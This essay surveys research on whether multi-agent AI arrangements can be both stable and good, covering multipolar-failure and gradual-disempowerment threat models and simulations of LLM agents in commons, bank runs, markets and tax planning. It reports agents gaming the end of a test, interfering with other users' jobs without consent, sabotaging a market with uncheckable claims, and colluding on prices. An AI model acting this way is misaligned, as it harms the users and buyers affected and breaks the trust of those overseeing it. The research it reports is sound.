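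Suppose two populations of agents start at the same size. One grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. After a hundred years the second population makes up 29% of the total, and after five hundred, about 1%.

The second population's share is shrinking, but the total is growing, and the second population is far larger than when it began. It doesn't have to shrink in size unless the two populations compete for something that can't grow, such as land. Even then, it could grow as fast as its rival for now and enjoy itself later, if its values last that long. Whether they would is probably the hardest part of the argument to assess.

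Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed. But an institution strong enough to control evolution everywhere would be very hard to remove, and its persistence would not show that it was good either.

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes futures in which humanity dies out even though no single person or machine causes it. In one story, automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. A firm that slows down to protect people loses business to firms that don't, so it matters little who runs any one firm.

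Even if each firm's AI faithfully serves its own shareholders, the result can be worse for all shareholders. This is one answer to critics who ask where the harm comes from if such a firm can join the web, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still pass the proceeds to its owners. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can save its owners $10 by polluting a river, and each firm's pollution does $100 of damage, spread equally across the owners of all the firms. A firm's own owners lose ten cents from its pollution, so its AI serves them by polluting. If every firm pollutes, each firm's owners save $10 and lose $100.

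This is the public goods game again, and it has familiar remedies, such as a law against polluting the river. Faithful AI negotiators might make it easier to agree on such laws. Critch's story is most worrying if the web grows faster than people can agree on rules for it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers and taxpayers. If AI systems fill those roles, these institutions can last, and even grow, while ordinary people gradually lose influence over them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content.

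A sceptic could point to pensioners, who no longer work but do well in many countries. They can vote, and many own property. People could also use AI advisers to notice when they are losing influence and organise against it. These replies are stronger where elections are fair and ownership is widespread than where a small group controls both the government and the AI companies.

All three arguments describe possibilities without giving a good estimate of how likely they are. Simulations support only the weaker claim that a group of agents can last without doing well. For instance, imitation left groups of 64 agents with little of the welfare they could have attained, and in one simulated town all ten agents survived while crime kept rising.

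### Survival as a floor

The best defence of persistence treats it as a minimum requirement rather than something to maximise. An operator first sets the minimum, such as a 99% chance that the lake lasts the year, and then chooses the policy with the highest welfare among those that meet it. The table applies this method to the lake where the fish fail to breed 2% of the time.

| Policy | Chance that the lake lasts the year | Average catch |
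|---|---|---|
| Take nothing | 100% | 0 |
| Take 50 tonnes every month | 80% | 548 |
| Take half of whatever is in the lake | over 99.9% | 568 |

Someone who maximised survival would choose the first policy, but an operator with a 99% survival floor would choose the third. After one bad month the third group takes 25 tonnes instead of 50, so it would lose the lake only if a year had at least four bad months. Adopting the floor sacrifices nothing compared with the fixed quota, which is worse on both counts.

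A floor does reduce the total catch when a reckless policy would yield more. In a year without bad months, the group could take all 100 tonnes in December instead of 50, raising its total catch from 600 to 650 but leaving no fish for January. The lake would still technically have lasted until the final harvest. To rule this out, the operator has to require that the stock can still recover after the last month. Otherwise, agents may act as if nothing matters after the test ends, as GPT-5's agents seem to have done in SovSim.

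Any floor can rule out a good policy that narrowly misses it. An operator can show how much the exact level matters by reporting the best attainable welfare at several floors, such as 90%, 95% and 99%. If a slightly lower floor would greatly increase the catch, the people who depend on the lake can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

No floor on the lake alone would stop one agent from taking 46 tonnes while the others take 1 each. A minimum of 7 tonnes for each agent would, but it still allows one agent to take 22 while the others take 7 each. Choosing between that split and 10 each requires a view about distribution. Sen's index, the Nash product and maximin all rank 10 each higher, while the total is the same for both.

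Sometimes no policy meets the floor. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates what a social planner could achieve, to test whether the resource can be sustained at all. It also compares agents with a model of open, uncoordinated use to show how much of a collapse was avoidable. In Rehm's harshest version without the reserve, the lake cannot feed five agents for long, so a rule that everyone must survive doesn't help decide what to do next. If the rule counts exile as survival, removing someone can even look like a success.

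An operator also has to decide what the floor protects. It makes sense to require that the lake lasts and that the people who rely on it can eat. There is much less reason to protect the current way of sharing the fish, because four agents with 1 tonne each may need to break that arrangement to get a better one. A revolt that halves the catch for two months and ends in an equal split reduces the total catch by 50 tonnes, but each of the four then gets 9 tonnes more every month.

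## Can an arrangement be both stable and good?

An arrangement can often be both stable and good if someone can change the rules. In the one-round public goods game, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its unit. Suppose the operator fines every defector 0.6. Contributing is then the better choice whatever the others do, so all four agents contribute, nobody pays a fine, and the total rises from 4 to 8. The exploitability-welfare frontier shows how much temptation a planner must tolerate under fixed rules, whereas the fine removes the temptation. The fine is an example of mechanism design, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes as the study of rules that align individual incentives with a socially desirable outcome. To impose the fine, the operator must find out who defected. If that uses up more than 4 units a round, the group is better off without the fine.

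Sometimes the rules are needed only for a while. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent learned which incentives would make other learning agents cooperate. In some games the agents kept cooperating after the planner was switched off, while in others the planner had to keep intervening, though less and less often. One possible reason from game theory is that agents that have learned to hunt stag together have no reason to stop when a subsidy ends, but agents in the public goods game would gain by defecting as soon as the fine disappeared.

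### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use such rules. They put six models into four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

One mechanism they added was a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. Two agents that delegate get 2 each. An agent that defects against a delegating partner gets 1, because the mediator defects too. Delegating therefore never yields less than defecting, and it yields more if the other agent also delegates.

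A contract works through payments. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the experiments, the agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can make the cooperative outcome an equilibrium. Repeated play and detailed reputation records can do the same if another round is likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. For instance, if neither agent delegates to the mediator, an agent that starts delegating alone still gets a payoff of 1. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents reach the better equilibrium.

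In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record visible | 0.32 | not tested |
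| The same, plus the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When Willis and colleagues let users copy whoever earned more, without a mechanism to reward cooperation, selfishness spread through the large groups and outcomes got worse. Here the mechanism made cooperative play profitable, so the same kind of selection pressure favoured it and outcomes became much better.

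The weak results for reputation are surprising. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and more information about past partners didn't help.

Contracts produced the highest average in the mixed population, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a form of contract that can rule out wasteful equilibria but leaves welfare unequally distributed.

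### Stopping a bank run

In those games the payoffs were fixed in advance. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies agents whose decisions change what is left for everyone else. In one simulation, fifteen depositors have 15 units in a bank. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying until the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank holds little cash, so it pays most withdrawals by selling long-term assets for 0.85 when they would have been worth 1.131 at maturity.

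The bank fails after about 8.5 units of withdrawals, when it can no longer cover what it owes. If it fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 per unit. A depositor that had to make one final choice should therefore stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, but fear can still set off a run.

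Fu and colleagues compared this baseline with three ways for depositors to commit themselves:

- **Compensated commitments.** The bank offers a bonus to depositors that promise to stay. Accepting locks in the deposit, and the bank pays the bonus only if it survives.
- **Agreements.** The bank asks depositors to commit without pay. They can leave after giving one round's notice, and the bank can publish a certified total of the committed deposits.
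- **Coalitions.** Depositors organise themselves. Members see one another's deposits, can vote to announce the total, and must wait three rounds to leave.

All three reduce the incentive to run by limiting how many others can run. Once depositors lock in a little over 6.5 units, the bank can survive even if everyone else withdraws, so a depositor that knows this earns more by staying. Coalitions reached an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone.

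Bonuses also make staying more attractive, but they add to the bank's debts. If the bank promised five depositors 0.1 each, it would fail after about 6.2 units of withdrawals instead of 8.5, with ten units still available to withdraw. A bank that offers bonuses can therefore withstand fewer withdrawals if too few depositors accept.

A second simulation involves eight creditors whose loans to a borrower come due at different times, mostly before the borrower's assets mature. Each creditor can demand repayment or extend its loan. The table covers seven models, with five runs each. Welfare here means welfare efficiency, and the total includes the bank or borrower.

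| | Bank run: welfare | Bank survived | Loans: welfare | Borrower paid everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.22 | 8 of 35 | 0.17 | 6 of 35 |
| Compensated commitments | 0.51 | 19 of 35 | 0.51 | 18 of 35 |
| Agreements | 0.62 | 25 of 35 | 0.63 | 22 of 35 |
| Coalitions | 0.74 | 26 of 35 | 0.56 | 20 of 35 |

Fu and colleagues also varied the financial conditions for four of the models. Under the standard conditions, which they call stable, coalitions raised these four models' bank-run welfare from 0.04 to 0.75. The improvement looks larger than in the table partly because the four exclude DeepSeek and MiniMax, the two models that did best without help.

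The averages combine very different results across models. With coalitions, the bank survived every run for five of the models, one run in five for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek's bank had already survived every run at baseline, so coalitions could not raise its survival rate. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since a mechanism that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of about 40%.

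Some of the benefit may also come from fresher information rather than commitment. Depositors normally saw the bank's finances one round late, but news about agreements and coalitions could reach them in the same round. Even so, the result is good evidence that stability and welfare can rise together when a collapse destroys value and the good outcome is already an equilibrium.

### A market under attack

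Contracts did much worse in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produce and barter three goods. Each agent could make one of the goods. It lost 1 for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. When it received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods and send nothing back.

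The market ran for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules, and the agents could always talk. Starting in round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheat, until these programs made up 16 of the 34 participants. The table gives the average total payoff of an honest agent.

| Rules added to communication | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A mediator carries out any trade that both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
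| A regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Agents can pay a fee to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than communication alone. The market without formal rules did not collapse, although nearly half its participants eventually cheated. Its agents already had a reason to be honest, because they remembered past partners and expected to meet them again. Adding a mechanism to such a market can do more harm than good.

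Contracts seem to have failed because they hindered trade. The agents had to negotiate one for each trade, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. They also broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single agreed contract covered a simple game.

The ranking of the top mechanisms depends on the measure. The mediated market had the highest average payoff but a Gini coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.07 under the regulator. The two are nearly tied on Sen's index, at about 1,212 for mediation and 1,200 for regulation.

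Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market, and revised the instructions five times. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. This reduced the honest agents' payoff by 13.3%, but the market kept running.

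That is encouraging, but each figure comes from one run, and the first version of the saboteurs raised the honest agents' payoff by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade. Chance could also explain part of a change that size, up or down. The saboteurs attacked only the mediated market, so the results don't show how much of its resilience came from the mediator.

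### What contracts cannot cover

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts cannot distinguish every situation that matters, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. Agents that give weight to others' welfare, which the paper calls prosocial agents, can make up this loss.

Suppose wrapping a parcel costs a courier $1 and saves the firm $5 on a wet day but nothing on a dry one, and half of all days are wet. If nobody can prove afterwards what the weather was, a contract can only require wrapping always or never. Always wrapping yields an average net gain of $1.50 a day, while wrapping only on wet days would yield $2, and no contract can recover the 50-cent difference. But a courier's agent that values a dollar for the firm at more than 20 cents to itself will wrap only on wet days without being told to.

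It is difficult to keep such agents in use. A courier who switched to a selfish agent would save $1 on every wet day, and by assumption the firm could not prove that anything was wrong. Tewolde and colleagues similarly object that prosocial prompting and training depend on users or developers choosing to apply them. Prosocial agents can thus solve the welfare problem, but the stability problem then returns among the people who choose the agents.

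It also matters whose welfare the agents care about. Two pricing agents that care about each other's profits but not about shoppers would find it easier to keep prices high.

### Talk that binds nobody

Even non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk, can make behaviour steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. The agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

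Persistence of behaviour differs from strategic stability. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that exchanged messages were more likely to keep cooperating, although each could have gained in any single round by defecting. Payoffs also rose by 0.40 to 1.04 per agent per round, depending on the game, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Some of the improvement may have come from messages interrupting a habit of these models, more than from strategic use of language. Without messages, two of the four models switched options in nearly every round, even in a game where both players always did best by choosing the same one. When Lorè and colleagues replayed past decisions with Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, but irrelevant text also reduced it by 7.4 points.

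The effect also varied with the setting. Messages made behaviour steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and context. They made it less steady in five, all in social or team contexts. Steadier behaviour is also not necessarily good for everyone. In Anthropic's pricing game, a private channel helped sellers agree on minimum prices.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

Another way to avoid conflict between agents is to have one agent act for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a release.

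Separate agents usually did worse than the coordinator, even when they could talk to each other. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the code queue, teams achieved 81%, compared with 92% for the coordinator. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

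Selfishness explains only part of this. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before it had read the others' messages. These teams were failing to coordinate, not giving up welfare to gain stability, so better procedures could improve the result without anyone sacrificing much.

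The best remedy depended on the cause. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead that had no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users outperformed the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the code queue, a lead and a shared priority list raised the result to 97%, though Opus 5 agents did about as well with only the list.

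Allowing only a lead agent to check out made little difference to group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 47.4% succeeded with this restriction, compared with 45.5% with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

Total value was sometimes higher when agents harmed other users. On the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it.

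A coordinator faces the same issue more openly, because it must decide whose request to turn down. Colleagues who share a budget may accept that, but a firm and a courier bargaining over pay are unlikely to trust the same agent to make that decision.

### Planners that maximise welfare

A planner can also search for good rules by trial and error, scoring each attempt with a social welfare function. The AI Economist, an early project of this kind, used reinforcement learning to set taxes in a simulated economy. Its planner tried to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

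*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and the workers. Up to a hundred workers, with skills based on US income data, choose how many hours to work. The planner sets tax rates and divides the revenue equally among the workers. It aims for an equilibrium in which no worker would gain by changing its hours and no other tax schedule would score higher once the workers adjusted.

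The planner therefore has to wait before judging a tax. A new tax on high incomes may look excellent on the first day, when everyone still works the same hours as before, and much worse once high earners have cut their hours. Karten and colleagues varied the number of steps between tax changes.

| Steps in a tax year | Steps in the whole run | Share of the best attainable welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
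| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

In a separate measurement, workers' payoffs stopped changing noticeably about 120 steps after a tax change, which fits the levelling-off at 128. Waiting longer brings no further gain and keeps a bad tax in place longer. But the runs with short tax years were also much shorter overall, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. The number of attempts alone can't explain the pattern, though, because the planners had between about 23 and 47 tax years to experiment, and the run with the longest years had the fewest.

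According to the abstract, the language-model planner improves on solutions from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the detailed comparisons, however, Saez-style tax schedules that Karten and colleagues tuned from the planner's solution did better. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised measured welfare 93% above its level under current US federal rates, and the tuned schedule raised it 114%.

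Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held the third about 25% below them. The voting rule worked as intended and the majority lasted, but the result was unfair. With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

### Choosing what to maximise

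These percentages also depend on the planner's definition of welfare. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's payoff by that worker's pre-tax income, so that poorer workers count for more. A worker who earns $50,000 and has a payoff of 1,000 adds 0.02 to the score. If a tax leads the worker to earn only $25,000 and the payoff drops to 800, the contribution rises to 0.032. The planner would count this as an improvement although the worker is worse off. They report that pre-tax incomes stayed steady, so there is no sign that their planner exploited this, but a more capable one might.

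Even a small technical choice can change which society a planner tries to build. Society B, with payoffs of 25, 5, 5 and 5, scores higher on Sen's index than society C, where all four agents get 6. But if the planner divides the Gini by 0.75, its maximum for four agents, equality runs from 0 to 1. Equality times the total is then 0.5 × 40 = 20 for B and 1 × 24 = 24 for C, so the planner would aim for C. The planner can find the best rules for either objective but cannot determine which objective is right.

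Simple targets can fail too. Fu and colleagues ran a third simulation, in which investors pledge money to a project that launches once it has enough. With Claude Sonnet 5, paying investors to commit raised launches from none in five runs to all five, but welfare fell from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator who measured success by launches would still have adopted the payments. Welfare can fall because pledged money earns no interest while it waits, so a late launch can be worth less than leaving the money in the bank.

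The most serious errors in judging an arrangement come from leaving out people it affects. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, and the two sellers in the pricing example could collude this way. Undercutting the shared $7 price would raise a seller's profit that day from $25 to $48. If the sellers sign an enforceable contract requiring anyone who undercuts to pay the other $24, undercutting yields only $24. The $7 price is then stable even for a single day, without any threat of later retaliation, and the buyers bear the cost.
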